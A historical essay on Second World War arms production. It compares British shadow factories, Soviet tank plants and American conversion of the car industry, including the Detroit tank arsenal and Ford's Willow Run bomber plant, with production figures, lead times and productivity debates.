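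Beaverbrook's famous surge in aircraft production in the summer of 1940 also depended on earlier work. Quarterly deliveries rose from 2,381 aircraft in the first quarter to 4,607 in the third. But monthly output had already grown by nearly 50 per cent between March and May, and the new aluminium plants that the Air Ministry had planned before the war were coming into operation. Beaverbrook added longer working hours and first claim on skilled labour. He also put immediate output ahead of later needs. The industry ran down its stocks of material, made far fewer spare parts, and moved 468 machine tools out of the unfinished Hercules engine factories. Deliveries fell to 4,110 in the fourth quarter as the stocks ran out and German bombs disrupted work.

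Historians seldom say how many months the shadow scheme saved, but the dates allow a rough estimate. Ford began work in 1939 on a shadow factory in Manchester for Rolls-Royce's Merlin engine and, even with wartime priority, took about two years to produce its first engines in 1941. If the Mercury firms had also waited until September 1939 and then needed two years, their first engines would have arrived in the autumn of 1941, over three years later than they did. Britain would have lacked the roughly 8,000 engines that these firms had delivered by June 1940. This estimate is an upper limit because the government could have spent the same money on expanding Bristol's own works.

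Preparing early also meant guessing which weapons to prepare for. Austin equipped its shadow factory at great expense to build 1,000 Battle bombers, but the Battle was obsolete by the time production started. After 1938, the ministry accepted a different risk by planning factories around bombers and engines still in development.

The planners had also missed several shortages further down the supply chain. In early 1940 light-alloy extrusions, the long shaped metal sections used in airframes, were scarce, and the aircraft industry almost stopped hiring for lack of material. By June 1941 the aircraft ministry was still waiting for 13,000 machine tools, and another 12,000 stood idle because they lacked equipment. Planners had assumed that aircraft factories would soon double their output by adding a second shift, which Hornby calls the least successful of the expansion policies.

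The car industry's latent capacity was also smaller than it looked, because planners had counted on it for several jobs at once. In April 1939 Rootes's export manager said that shadow work did not interfere with normal car production, according to Papers Past's *Shadow Factories in Britain*. But in wartime the army needed hundreds of thousands of trucks, while most car plants were equipped to make private cars and many of the industry's resources had gone to aircraft and armoured vehicles. In 1943 British factories made about 150,000 motor vehicles, and Britain got about 250,000 more from Canada and the United States.

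### Soviet tractor plants and the evacuation of 1941

The Soviet Union prepared within civilian industry. It opened giant tractor plants at Stalingrad in 1930, Kharkov in 1931 and Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, in 1933, using American designs and machinery. Military planners wanted these plants to be able to switch to tanks in a war. The plants had foundries, presses and workers who understood engines and tracks, but they still needed armour, guns and new tooling. When the government ordered Chelyabinsk to build the KV heavy tank in June 1940, the plant took until the end of December to assemble a trial tank. The Stalingrad plant began preparing to build the T-34 medium tank before the German invasion, and it built about 1,250 of the roughly 3,000 that Soviet factories completed in 1941.

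In the five months after Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, the Soviet government moved more than 1,500 large industrial enterprises east by rail. The main T-34 factory left Kharkov that autumn for a railway wagon plant at Nizhny Tagil in the Urals, and delivered its first 25 tanks there in December. It restarted quickly because it brought its machines, drawings and many of its workers to a large plant that already had buildings and power. Chelyabinsk took in a tank factory from Leningrad and an engine factory from Kharkov. In the summer of 1942 it began making T-34s about a month after receiving the order, but it had already been making heavy tanks for a year.

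Soviet factories built about 6,600 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1941, 24,400 in 1942 and 24,100 in 1943. Output almost quadrupled from 1941 to 1942, during the German invasion, although more than a third of the 1942 total were light tanks, which were much easier to make. Output could rise this fast because the Soviet Union had spent a decade building heavy industry and the designs were already in production.

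Soviet weapons production also depended on taking resources from the rest of the economy. Tractor production fell from about 31,600 in 1940 to about 1,100 in 1943, while farms were losing men and horses to the army. National output shrank by about a third between 1940 and 1942, and the war effort used roughly 60 per cent of what remained. Many civilians went hungry, and some starved, including workers in the Urals. Factories left out parts they could not get, such as the rubber rims on tank wheels. American and British shipments of food, trucks, metals and locomotives later eased some of the shortages, which let Soviet plants keep concentrating on weapons.

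## The American car industry and the tank programme, 1940–1943

The United States could send so many trucks abroad because it had by far the largest car industry in the world. In 1938 its factories built about 2.5 million cars, while the rest of the world built 1.5 million, according to *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026). The car makers had been preparing to make weapons since 1940, so they did not switch from cars to weapons almost overnight after Pearl Harbor, as is popularly believed. Car production did stop within weeks, once the government banned it in January 1942, and by July about 95 per cent of the industry was working on defence production. But the car makers built many of their tanks and aircraft in new buildings that had never produced a car.

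### The 18-month expectation

Business leaders shared the military planners' 18-month forecast, according to CSBA. The War Department wrote four industrial mobilisation plans between 1930 and 1939, which relied on civilian factories for 90 per cent of munitions. Most of the planners were officers with little experience of industry, and Wanek thinks this is why they underestimated how hard it would be to adapt those factories. Their timetable also started with a declaration of war, so it did not allow for a large expansion in peacetime.

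The Army's purchasing records allow a rough test of the forecast. Crawford and Cook (1952), in *Procurement*, give the value of everything the War Department received each quarter. Deliveries levelled off at about $9.2 billion a quarter at the end of 1943. In the last quarter of 1941, 18 months after the fall of France, they had reached only $1.7 billion, or 19 per cent of that level. Contract prices later fell, so the share was probably smaller when measured in physical goods.

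The forecast looks much more accurate if the 18 months start with the declaration of war in December 1941, as the planners intended. Deliveries had reached 84 per cent of their eventual level by the second quarter of 1943, but industry had by then been expanding for three years, twice as long as the planners had allowed.

### Educational orders

Educational orders, like the one Winchester received for the M1 rifle, were the main attempt to shorten this process before the war. A 1920 law had allowed them, and Congress funded them in June 1938. An order paid for special tools and gave a firm's workers practice in meeting military specifications, as Naval History and Heritage Command's *gearing up victory* explains. The firm also had to study the design, suggest changes to make mass production easier, and prove that its methods worked. The Army's purchasing officers learned from the orders too,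 since few of them had dealt with large manufacturers.

Educational orders did not give firms the capacity to make a weapon in quantity. They also required a design worth learning to make, and the Army had none for tanks. Between 1920 and 1935 it built only 35 tanks, all with hand tools and each to a different design. It placed just two educational orders for tanks before the war, and Wanek finds that neither meaningfully improved manufacturers' readiness.

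The government's own arsenals could not make up the difference. In 1939 about 80 per cent of their machine tools were more than 18 years old. A senator who toured them in early 1940 compared them to a plant that had stood abandoned for 20 years.

### How much of the car industry could convert

By October 1941 the car makers had scheduled 62 per cent of their defence work for new government-funded plants and 38 per cent for their own converted plants. Early estimates of how much of the industry's existing plant could be converted ranged from 15 to 50 per cent, with the industry's own estimates near the low end.

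The car makers had good technical arguments. Tanks and large aircraft parts needed bigger and stronger buildings than most car plants had, and a tank line needed a different layout and many more machine tools. Much of the machinery in a car plant was unsuitable. Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to make aircraft engines.

The car makers also had commercial reasons to give a low estimate. Car sales had nearly doubled between 1938 and 1941, and a firm that converted its plant to weapons production risked losing customers to one that did not. Robert Patterson, the under-secretary of war, later told a Senate committee that the industry had supplied inaccurate figures on convertibility. The committee noted that the car makers changed their position only after restrictions made it impossible to keep building cars. Wanek finds no direct evidence that the car makers deliberately misled the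 government.

The 62 per cent figure can't settle the dispute, because it reflects what the firms would agree to while they could still sell cars. A government that had stopped car production in 1940 would probably have got more out of the existing plants, but it would still have needed new ones for the largest products.

Car plants converted most easily to making products that resembled cars. They made trucks and jeeps in their existing space, along with many components for tanks and aircraft. The Army received about 54,700 six-wheel-drive 2½-ton trucks in 1941, when car production was still close to a record. Deliveries of quarter-ton trucks, nearly all of them jeeps, rose from 15,401 in 1941 to 177,759 in 1942, according to Crawford and Cook. That is a doubling time of about 3.4 months. Output then stayed at roughly 180,000 a year through 1944, so the jeep programme had reached almost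 full output by the end of its second year.

### New plants and the wait for machine tools

As in Britain and Germany, the state paid for the new plants because manufacturers would not take the risk. In August 1940 the American government set up the Defense Plant Corporation, which paid for factories and machinery and leased them to private firms. The firms ran them for a fee, in an arrangement much like that of the British shadow factories. Half of the $1.53 billion the corporation spent on plants for the War Department went on plants for car makers.

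New construction mattered even more for aircraft. *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9* records that the floor space of aircraft factories grew from 13 million square feet before the war to more than 167 million in 1943. That is about a thirteenfold increase, not far below the roughly sixteenfold rise in annual aircraft output between 1939 and 1944. The aircraft also became much heavier, so the number built understates the growth in production.

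A factory could not start production without machine tools, which took six to twelve months to arrive. In 1940 only about 200 firms, averaging fewer than 100 employees each, made most of American industry's machine tools. Many hesitated to expand because a cancelled order or an early peace could bankrupt them.

Weapons makers usually ordered their tools only after settling their main contract with the Army, which made the wait longer. A firm that signed in January and ordered a lathe in March with a nine-month wait could not start cutting parts until December, even if its building was ready in June. Some firms responded by hoarding machines, which then stood idle while other plants needed them.

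The Defense Plant Corporation dealt with part of this problem by ordering tools before any particular contractor needed them. It placed its first large orders, worth $235 million, in May 1941, and its orders peaked at $1.36 billion in 1942. Toolmakers could then expand without worrying about who would buy their output, and contractors could draw on the pool of tools instead of joining the queue. The government could have done this a year earlier, so some of the delay was a failure of planning. But toolmakers also needed time to find skilled workers and build more machines for their own shops.

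### Building the Detroit tank arsenal

When Germany invaded France in May 1940, the US Army had 28 tanks ready for combat. It turned first to locomotive manufacturers, which had the cranes and heavy equipment to handle large pieces of steel. William Knudsen, who had left the presidency of General Motors to organise defence production for the government, thought these firms were too used to building a few specialised machines at a time. In his first week in the job he called K. T. Keller, the president of Chrysler. *Enough and On Time* (Bos and Talbot, 2001) repeats a legend that Keller said Chrysler could make tanks and then asked where he could see one.

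Chrysler had idle space in its own plants but preferred to save it for cars. It agreed instead to run a new government plant on farmland north of Detroit. Chrysler's engineers collected the blueprints of the Army's newest medium tank, the M2A1, and built a full-size wooden model in four and a half weeks. On 15 August 1940 the Army signed a contract to spend $21 million on the plant and pay $33,500 for each tank.

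Ground preparation began on 11 September and steel framing two months later. Meanwhile engineers planned the layout, which needed more than 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 jigs and fixtures. In late January 1941 workers began moving in machinery before the last wall was up, and a steam locomotive heated the building until its power plant was ready. The first tank moved under its own power on 11 April, and the arsenal officially opened on 24 April.

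The lead time from contract to first vehicle was therefore about eight months, compared with about 25 months for the Spitfire plant at Castle Bromwich. Chrysler saved time by designing the tank, the layout and the tooling while builders put up the plant. It also ordered machine tools early, before the queue for them peaked. But the first vehicle was a pilot model, and the arsenal had only 230 hourly workers at that point.

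Reaching full output took much longer. The arsenal shipped its 500th tank in early December 1941, having averaged about 65 a month since April. It delivered its 2,000th the following spring, which implies an average of roughly 330 a month over the winter. In December 1942, 28 months after the contract, it delivered 907 tanks, its highest monthly total of the war, with almost 5,400 workers.

By then the arsenal was mainly a final assembly plant for parts from more than 700 suppliers, so a tank built in a new factory still depended heavily on converted factories. More than half of the mechanical work in a Sherman tank went into the transmission and final drive, according to the wartime caption of *Workers assembling transmission and final drive on M4 military tank* (Detroit Public Library). Chrysler made these for its own tanks and sold them to other tank makers.

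Engines are an even better example of using existing tools. The standard engine in the first tanks was also used in aircraft, and engine supply was the biggest bottleneck in tank production in 1941, according to History of War's *Medium Tank M3A4*. That June the Army asked Chrysler for an engine that it could make on the machines it already had. Chrysler joined five six-cylinder car engines into a 30-cylinder engine of 425 horsepower. General Motors similarly joined two diesel truck engines. These engines were heavier and more complicated than a purpose-built one, but the companies could make them without waiting for new tools.

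### Tank output, 1940–1943

The Army's totals come from Crawford and Cook, and the growth figures are calculated from those totals. The last two columns compare each year with the period before it. The 1942 and 1943 totals include a few heavy tanks.

| Period | Light tanks | Medium tanks | All tanks | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To end of 1940 | 325 | 6 | 331 | – | – |
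| 1941 | 2,591 | 1,461 | 4,052 | 12.2 | about 3.5 months |
| 1942 | 10,947 | 14,049 | 24,997 | 6.2 | 4.6 months |
| 1943 | 8,212 | 21,250 | 29,497 | 1.2 | 50 months |

The growth factor for 1941 is unreliable because the 331 tanks cover the 18 months from July 1939 to December 1940 and include tanks the Army already had when the period began. If factories had built all 331 evenly over the 18 months, they would have made about 18 a month, and the 1941 average of 338 a month would be 18 times as high. If they had built all of them in the second half of 1940, the rate would have been 55 a month and the factor only six. The doubling time is about three and a half months in both cases, because the second assumption also shortens the interval between the two periods.

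Newspapers at the time mostly reported percentages. In August 1941 the Auckland Star's *War Production* (1941) carried a Washington report that output of medium tanks had risen by 237 per cent, but it did not give the number of tanks, which was still small. The same report put deliveries of light tanks at about 225 a month. President Roosevelt had raised the goal that year to 800 light tanks and 2,000 medium ones.

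Light tanks made up nearly two thirds of the 1941 total. Most came from American Car and Foundry, a railway-car maker that built them in its existing Pennsylvania works. So converted heavy-industry factories supplied much of the early output, and the new plants supplied most of the later growth. The Detroit arsenal and a second government plant, run by General Motors' Fisher Body division, eventually built 40 per cent of all American wartime tanks.

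The number of tanks built also understates the growth in output in 1943, because factories shifted from light tanks towards medium ones, which weighed roughly twice as much. If each medium tank counts as two light ones, output rose by about 30 per cent that year instead of 18.

### From the M3 to the M4

Before Chrysler could make any M2A1s, the Army decided the tank was obsolete because its 37-millimetre gun was too small for the war in Europe. The Army wanted a 75-millimetre gun but did not yet have a turret that could carry one. The replacement, the M3, therefore had its main gun in the side of the hull, where it could turn only a little to the left or right. The M4, better known as the Sherman, had its gun in a turret that could turn all the way round.

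Chrysler had barely started building the M3 when the Army declared it obsolete too. The Detroit arsenal changed to the M4 in July 1942 without stopping production. Wanek attributes this to the car makers' practice in changing models every year. It also helped that the M4 kept much of the M3's lower hull, running gear and engine, so the plant could keep many of its tools.

Switching to the Sherman earlier would have meant fewer tanks in 1942. M3s made up about a third of the medium tanks the Army received that year, and it accepted 6,258 of them in all, although it knew that a better design was coming. Before the Sherman arrived, those orders gave the arsenal a year of practice and Allied armies a usable tank.

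An early order for the M2A4 light tank involved 2,800 different parts and 2,000 blueprints. Changing even one part might require a new fixture at a supplier, and the whole line could stop if that supplier was late.

### Alloy steel, tracks and surplus capacity

About nine tenths of a tank's components used high-grade steel strengthened with metals such as nickel. The car industry had used 18 per cent of the country's steel in 1939 and also used a lot of nickel. When carmakers learned in 1941 that restrictions were coming, they tried to build more cars first, and steel companies rushed to supply them. Wanek argues that the government was slow to restrict car production, and that this caused shortages in tank production that lasted until 1943.

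Army engineers responded by changing the composition of many parts to use less of the scarce metals, with little effect on the strength of the armour or the reliability of the components. The shortage of steel tracks was a worse problem. By Wanek's account, in November 1942 it left more than 10,000 tanks unfinished on their due date, equal to two fifths of that year's output.

Demand was already falling by then. In January 1942 Roosevelt had called for 45,000 tanks that year, far more than the Army thought it needed. The Army cut its requirements that autumn, partly because it had always planned to and partly because nickel, copper, aluminium and rubber were scarce. Output levelled off just as the last of the new plants were reaching full production.

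By 1943 there were 16 tank plants with a combined capacity of 7,705 tanks a month, but output peaked at about 4,000. The average for 1943 was about 2,460 a month, less than a third of capacity. The Detroit arsenal averaged 551 a month, though it had delivered 907 in December 1942. The doubling time of 50 months in 1943 therefore reflects how many tanks the Army wanted rather than how fast the plants could have expanded.

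The capacity figure of 7,705 tanks a month probably overstates what the country could have made. It covers only the plants that built the tanks, and the track shortage suggests that their suppliers could not have kept up. Those plants had also taken machine tools that other programmes needed, although some of the tools would not have suited other work. Four of the 16 plants closed by the end of 1943. Around the same time, Chrysler's aircraft engine plant in Chicago still had only three quarters of the 7,000 or so machine tools it required.

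## Willow Run and how fast wartime factories learned

While Chrysler was building tanks north of Detroit, Ford was preparing to mass-produce a much more complicated machine, the B-24 Liberator, at Willow Run, 30 miles west of the city. The B-24 was a four-engine heavy bomber from Consolidated Aircraft of San Diego. It had about 450,000 parts, 30 times as many as a car, according to Trainor's *How Ford's Willow Run Assembly Plant Helped Win World War II*.

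Charles Sorensen, Ford's production chief, toured Consolidated's plant in January 1941 and found workers fitting each bomber together by hand. He stayed up that night sketching a factory that would finish a bomber every hour. In his memoir, which Strategos' *Willow Run* reprints, he recalled taking Consolidated a $200 million proposal the next day, backed only by a pencil sketch. Consolidated and a government adviser offered Ford an order for a thousand sets of wings, but Sorensen insisted on building the whole aircraft.

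The Army at first wanted Willow Run to make mainly kits of bomber parts. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, gives the original plan as 100 kits a month, which Consolidated and Douglas Aircraft would assemble in Fort Worth and Tulsa. Planners then roughly tripled the size of the project in 1941, to 150 kits and 200 complete bombers a month.

### From letter of intent to a bomber an hour

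Most of the dates below come from *Chronology*, a list of events at the plant. The 1943 figure is calculated from the Army's totals.

| Date | Progress at Willow Run |
|---|---|
| December 1940 | The government asks Ford to build B-24s |
| 21 February 1941 | The Army issues letters of intent |
| 18 April 1941 | Ford breaks ground |
| Autumn 1941 | The plant makes its first parts while builders finish the roof and walls |
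| 10 September 1942 | First B-24 |
| End of 1942 | 56 bombers completed |
| 1943 | About 1,260 bombers, or 105 a month |
| March–April 1944 | About one bomber per working hour |

Sources disagree about the date of Willow Run's first aircraft. Weber's *A Historical Perspective* (2001) dates it to 1 October 1942, while Business Insider reports that a bomber called Ship 01 took off from the plant on 15 May. Ship 01 was probably a trial aircraft, since regular production was still months away.

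If the September date is right, the lead time was about 18 and a half months from the letters of intent, or 21 months from the government's first request. The date of peak production is also uncertain. *Chronology* puts it in March 1944, 37 months after the letters of intent, but the Army's history gives a peak of 428 bombers in August, which would be 42 months after.

Willow Run's famous rate of a bomber an hour counts only working hours. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, from The Henry Ford, the museum that holds Ford's archives, reports that the plant built 453 bombers in 468 hours in April 1944, or one every 62 minutes. The plant ran two nine-hour shifts a day, six days a week, so it finished about 17 bombers per working day.

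Willow Run was not as slow as its reputation suggests. The Army found that new aircraft assembly plants took an average of 18 months from the start of construction to produce their first acceptable aircraft, and 31 months to reach full operation. Willow Run took about 17 months to produce its first aircraft and at least 35 to reach its peak. The average includes fighter plants, which started faster than bomber plants. Ford's output looked worse because Sorensen had promised so much and the plant built so little in its first months.

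Once production had started, it rose from about 15 bombers a month in late 1942 to about 450 in April 1944. That is five doublings in 17 months, or one every three and a half months. But four fifths of the complete bombers that Ford delivered came in 1944 and 1945, starting nearly three years after the letters of intent. If the war had ended at the close of 1943, Ford would have delivered only about a fifth of them.

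### Hard tooling and a changing design

Sorensen's team divided the bomber into 11 major assemblies and 69 subassemblies, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. Each had its own place in the flow of work, so an inexperienced worker could learn one small job. This method requires parts that fit together without adjustment, so Ford relied on *hard tooling*. A hard steel die, for example, presses a sheet of aluminium into the same shape every time, but like a jig or fixture, it works for only one design.

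Ford could not start on the tools until it had reliable drawings. *Second Source Manufacturing* (Johnstone, 2022) explains that Consolidated's drawings of individual parts did not always match its full-size outlines of the aircraft. Skilled workers in San Diego resolved the differences as they built, but Ford's workers could not, so the company redid 30,000 drawings. It also took apart two complete B-24s in Dearborn, and a thousand tool designers worked around the clock for almost a year.

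Ford built 21,000 jigs and fixtures but used only about 11,000. Errors in the original drawings made some of the rest useless, and design changes made others obsolete. Trainor writes that some of the early steel dies damaged the aluminium and Ford had to redesign them. The Henry Ford museum, however, describes the steel dies as more precise and longer lasting than soft ones. Both accounts could be right if Ford solved the problem after the first attempts.

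Consolidated and the Army controlled the design, so Ford could not refuse changes. Crews in combat wanted more armour, guns or fuel, and a bomber used against submarines needed different equipment from one used against factories. Trainor reports that the Army demanded more upgrades to the B-24 than to any other American warplane, and that the changeovers caused long delays and expensive retooling.

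### Blocks and modification centres

Aircraft makers and the Army managed the design changes by building aircraft in *blocks*, batches with a fixed design. Engineers collected changes while one block was being built and introduced them together at the start of the next. If a change arrived during work on the 50th aircraft in a block of 200, it was first used on the 201st. The block number became part of the aircraft's name, as in B-24H-5 and B-24H-10. The Henry Ford's *Bibliography* lists a record of Ford's block changes among the company's 1943 papers.

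A delay of 150 aircraft was too long for some changes, so the Army sent finished bombers to modification centres. *The Production Record*, the next chapter of the Army's history, reports that the first centre opened in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942 and that 28 operated in total, though not all at once. In early 1943 Ford and the Army agreed that Willow Run would build more predictable designs and the centres would do most of the updating and customising.

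This arrangement kept the line moving but left a lot of work for the centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak, slightly more than Willow Run ever did. A modification might take a dozen hours or many hundreds, and heavy bombers needed the most work. Some bombers were therefore not ready for combat when they left the factory, and the Army considered the first 56 from Willow Run unfit for it.

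Manufacturers also sometimes neglected spare parts because they wanted a good record for delivering complete aircraft. In August 1943 the Army ordered plants to build up to 200 fewer B-24s so that they could make parts for the bombers already in service.

### Housing and labour

Sorensen had chosen a rural site with few homes nearby. Workers rented beds in eight-hour shifts or lived in tents and shacks. In August 1942, the state police evicted a group camping near the plant. Many other workers faced a long drive from Detroit and left for jobs closer to home.

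The government was slow to house the plant's workers. In May 1942 it announced 6,000 permanent homes, in August it cut the number to 2,500, and in October it decided to build temporary housing instead. The first dormitories opened in February 1943 and the first family apartments in August, two months after employment at the plant had peaked. Better planning could have prevented much of this delay, since Ford and the government knew more than a year earlier that the plant would need tens of thousands of workers.

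Trainor reports that in a typical month as many workers quit as Ford hired, and another 8,200 left for military service. Ford ran a school that could train 8,000 people a week, but it had to train a replacement for each worker who left. Turnover was high throughout the industry. In 1942 aircraft makers had to hire 2,100 workers to increase their workforce by 1,000.

Willow Run had 42,506 workers in June 1943 and 28,411 a year later, when output was close to its peak. The drop in workers exaggerates the gain in efficiency, because Ford had agreed in April 1943 to move some of the work elsewhere. Almost 1,000 other Ford plants and independent suppliers eventually made parts and subassemblies.

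That August the Army confronted Ford about missed schedules, and in September its procurement officers suggested that the government take over the plant. Senior officials rejected the idea but put more pressure on the company. That pressure alone can't explain the later rise in output, because by then Ford also had its tools, its suppliers, steadier designs and more housing for workers.

### Five plants building the same bomber

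Four other plants built B-24s, which allows a comparison between Ford's method and more traditional ones. Johnstone used the manufacturers' wartime progress reports to calculate the hours of labour each plant needed per pound of airframe.

| Plant | Operator | First delivery | Hours per lb, first recorded batch | Lowest hours per lb | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | Consolidated | Early 1940 | 1.93 | 0.47 | 22% |
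| Fort Worth | Consolidated | April 1942 | 2.59 | 0.52 | 26% |
| Willow Run | Ford | September 1942 | 21.25 | 0.16 | 29% |
| Tulsa | Douglas | April 1943 | 9.91 | 0.54 | 25% |
| Dallas | North American | July 1943 | 11.21 | 0.64 | 26% |

The first San Diego figure is low because the records evidently start well into production. On Johnstone's fitted curve, the first San Diego bomber took about 20 hours a pound, so Ford started out slightly less efficient than the company that had designed the aircraft. By the end, Ford needed about a third as many hours a pound as San Diego did at its best. Some of that advantage may come from Ford moving work to other plants, but Ford also had the highest learning rate of the five.

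Johnstone compares starting points by measuring the share of the first plant's improvement that does not carry over to the second. If the first plant has cut its labour from 20,000 hours per aircraft to 4,000, a second plant that loses 20 per cent of this improvement will need 7,200 hours for its first aircraft. The loss was only 3 per cent at Fort Worth, where Consolidated sent managers and engineers from San Diego. It was 47 per cent at Tulsa, 54 per cent at Dallas and 106 per cent at Willow Run.

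The Dallas plant had the same kind of trouble with drawings that had delayed Ford. Its drawings came from Ford, which was slow to pass on design changes, and North American eventually redrew them all. The three companies making the B-17, the other main American heavy bomber in Europe, avoided much of this by setting up a joint committee in May 1941. It coordinated drawings, schedules and purchases, and shared each company's improvements with the other two. The second and third B-17 plants lost just 12 and 2 per cent, and both eventually needed less labour per pound than Boeing's original plant.

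This is some of the best evidence that coordination can speed up a new plant, although the B-17 plants also benefited from working for established aircraft companies. Better design software does not seem to have solved the problem. Johnstone found an average loss of 38 per cent in six aircraft components from the past 30 years, compared with 36 per cent for the wartime bombers. Six components are too few to prove much, but all six had strong programmes for passing on lessons from the first plant.

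Managers were also scarce. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 each five years later. According to a study cited in *The Production Record*, the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on wartime expansion. In March 1943 the chairman of the Aircraft Production Board blamed management for the industry's delays, while the Army Air Forces blamed shortages of materials, mainly aluminium. Officials at the War Production Board, which directed American war production, countered that firms were ordering badly and hoarding metal. If they were right, some of the shortage was also a management problem.

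It is unclear whether Ford's method justified the delay. Willow Run produced more airframe weight in 1944 than any other American plant, and its output in its best month was half that of the entire German industry in its best month. The cost of each bomber fell from $379,000 to $216,000, according to Weber. But the plant reached full rate just as the Army was running out of uses for more B-24s. In September 1944 Ford was planning for 650 a month when the government cut its orders. Consolidated's methods had supplied usable bombers since 1940, long before Ford's hard tooling reached its very high rate.

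### Practice, time and pressure

Costs fell at all five plants, but the plants also gained better machines and steadier supplies as they gained experience. Economists usually struggle to separate these causes. When a factory produces steadily more, its cumulative output rises with time, so either experience or other improvements made over time could explain the fall in cost. Lower costs can also increase sales, which makes higher output a result of lower costs as well as a cause.

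The war reduced both problems because governments ordered weapons in response to events at the front, largely regardless of price, and because output rose, levelled off and then fell. Lafond and colleagues used this pattern to estimate the effects of experience and time separately. They collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity in ships, aircraft and Ford vehicles, data on the costs of more than 500 military products, and price indices for ten categories of contracts. A general trend over time explained about as much of the average fall in cost as experience did. A government that doubles its orders can therefore expect some extra saving, but much of the fall in cost would have come with time anyway.

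The size of the effect varied widely between products. The time trend also combines many factors, from better machine tools to knowledge gained in other industries, and the study doesn't separate them. Even the effect of experience may include research and new equipment as well as practice. Lafond and colleagues cite Peter Thompson's finding that earlier studies of Liberty ships, the standard American wartime cargo ships, greatly overestimated learning from practice because the shipyards had also installed more equipment.

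Ethan Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2024) examines how extra orders affected productivity at individual aircraft plants. He digitised wartime records of the plants' output, labour and equipment. Efficient plants may attract more orders, so simply comparing orders with productivity could be misleading. He therefore used changes in military strategy, which raised demand for some types of aircraft for reasons unrelated to any particular plant's performance.

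Ilzetzki found that higher demand raised productivity mainly in plants that were already short of capacity. These plants improved their production methods, outsourced more work and reduced absenteeism. Plants with spare machines and workers could use them to fill larger orders, so they had less reason to change. The 1943 decision to move work from Willow Run to suppliers fits this pattern, although one plant isn't enough to confirm it.

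Building spare capacity before a war shortens the lead time, as it did in Britain, but a plant with plenty of spare capacity may be slower to find better methods.

### Why manufacturing as a whole became less productive

In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) and later papers, by contrast, Alexander Field estimates that productivity in American manufacturing fell by 5.1 per cent a year from 1941 to 1945, or about 19 per cent in total. He measures output relative to labour and capital, and counts unused machines as capital, so they lower measured productivity.

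Productivity can rise on individual production lines while it falls across the whole sector. Suppose 100 workers each produce $10 of cars an hour, and the government moves 60 of them to bombers. At first the bomber workers each produce $4 an hour, and a year later they produce $6. Their productivity has risen by 50 per cent, but average output across all 100 workers has gone from $10 to $6.40 and then to $7.60, which is still 24 per cent below the original level.

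Field argues that something similar happened across American industry, as firms gave up products they knew well for ones they had barely made before. Japan's conquests cut off most natural rubber, and German submarines disrupted oil shipments. Plants stood idle for lack of materials that other firms were hoarding. Willow Run, for example, had completed only 56 bombers by the start of 1943, though it had about 37,000 workers that February.

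Aircraft makers did become much more productive during the war, going from 21 pounds of airframe per employee per month in January 1941 to 96 pounds in May 1944. This is compatible with Field's estimate, because those workers might have produced even more value in the industries they left.

Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that wartime production taught firms lasting lessons and left them with modern plants that the government had paid for, and that this helps explain why the economy stayed so productive after the war. Field replies that manufacturing productivity was still lower in 1948, when most factories had returned to civilian goods, than in 1941. He credits postwar prosperity more to progress made before the war.

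The size of the productivity decline Field finds also depends on how statisticians value weapons. B-24s had no ordinary market price, and later models were better than early ones. If official figures undervalue wartime output, they exaggerate the fall in productivity. Ilzetzki avoids much of this problem by counting physical output, but his results cover only aircraft, not the rest of manufacturing.

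Figures in *The Production Record* suggest that aircraft production grew more from hiring than from efficiency, although it credits new production techniques above any other factor. The weight of aircraft produced rose 45-fold between 1940 and 1944, while the workforce grew perhaps sixteenfold, so output per worker rose about 2.8 times. Of roughly five and a half doublings in output, four came from hiring more people and one and a half from each person producing more. The new techniques did help with the hiring, since they let firms use workers who had never built an aircraft.

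## The government powers behind production surges

American aircraft makers could hire on such a scale partly because the government had stopped other industries from competing with them for workers and metal. It used *command powers*, legal powers to ban civilian production, allocate materials or compel firms to take orders. It acquired these powers slowly, and for more than a year after the fall of France it relied mainly on persuasion.

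### From advice to orders, 1940–1942

The Army's interwar plans had called for one strong agency to direct the war economy. According to Wanek, Roosevelt rejected the last version in 1939 because he did not want to give up control of the economy or suffer politically for imposing controls in peacetime. When Germany attacked in the west in May 1940, he revived the National Defense Advisory Commission, a First World War body whose founding law Congress had never repealed.

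The commission's members were mostly executives like Knudsen, who served for a dollar a year. It had no overall head, the Army and Navy kept control of their own contracts, and firms could turn down its requests. It still helped start a $9 billion expansion programme with 531 manufacturers.

The Office of Production Management replaced the commission in January 1941, with Knudsen in charge. It was better organised but had little more authority. That spring Knudsen negotiated a 20 per cent cut in car output with the manufacturers, starting with the new model year in August. Leon Henderson, who ran a rival agency for prices and civilian supply, wanted a 50 per cent cut. In August the government settled on a mandatory cut of 43 per cent over the model year, with smaller reductions in the first months and larger ones later. The industry built about 3.8 million passenger cars in 1941, slightly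 more than in 1940.

In January 1942 Roosevelt set up the War Production Board under Donald Nelson and gave it authority over industry that earlier agencies had lacked. One of its first orders ended passenger car production, and the last cars left the line in early February. American factories made about 223,000 cars in 1942 and 139 in 1943. In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the president allocate any scarce material and made it a crime to disobey allocation orders.

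The car industry's defence share rose to an estimated 95.1 per cent by July 1942. This is weaker evidence of increased weapons output than it seems, because banning car production raises the share even if weapons output stays the same. If a firm with 80 workers on cars and 20 on tanks lays off the 80, its defence share rises from 20 to 100 per cent. According to Wanek, war production grew modestly in the first half of 1942 and rapidly only towards the end of the year, once the plants freed from car production had retooled.

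### Priority ratings and the Controlled Materials Plan

Stopping civilian production freed metal, but the government still had to decide which weapons would get it. It first did this with priority ratings. A military buyer attached a rating such as A-1-a or A-1-b to an order, and the supplier had to fill higher-rated orders first. A contractor could pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so the rating on a tank order could move the tank maker's steel order up the queue at the mill.

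Rating orders by urgency works if only a few are urgent. But the Army and Navy gave out high ratings so freely that officials had to add new grades above the old ones. A rating also gave a firm a place in the queue without limiting how much it could order, so firms asked early and for more metal than they needed.

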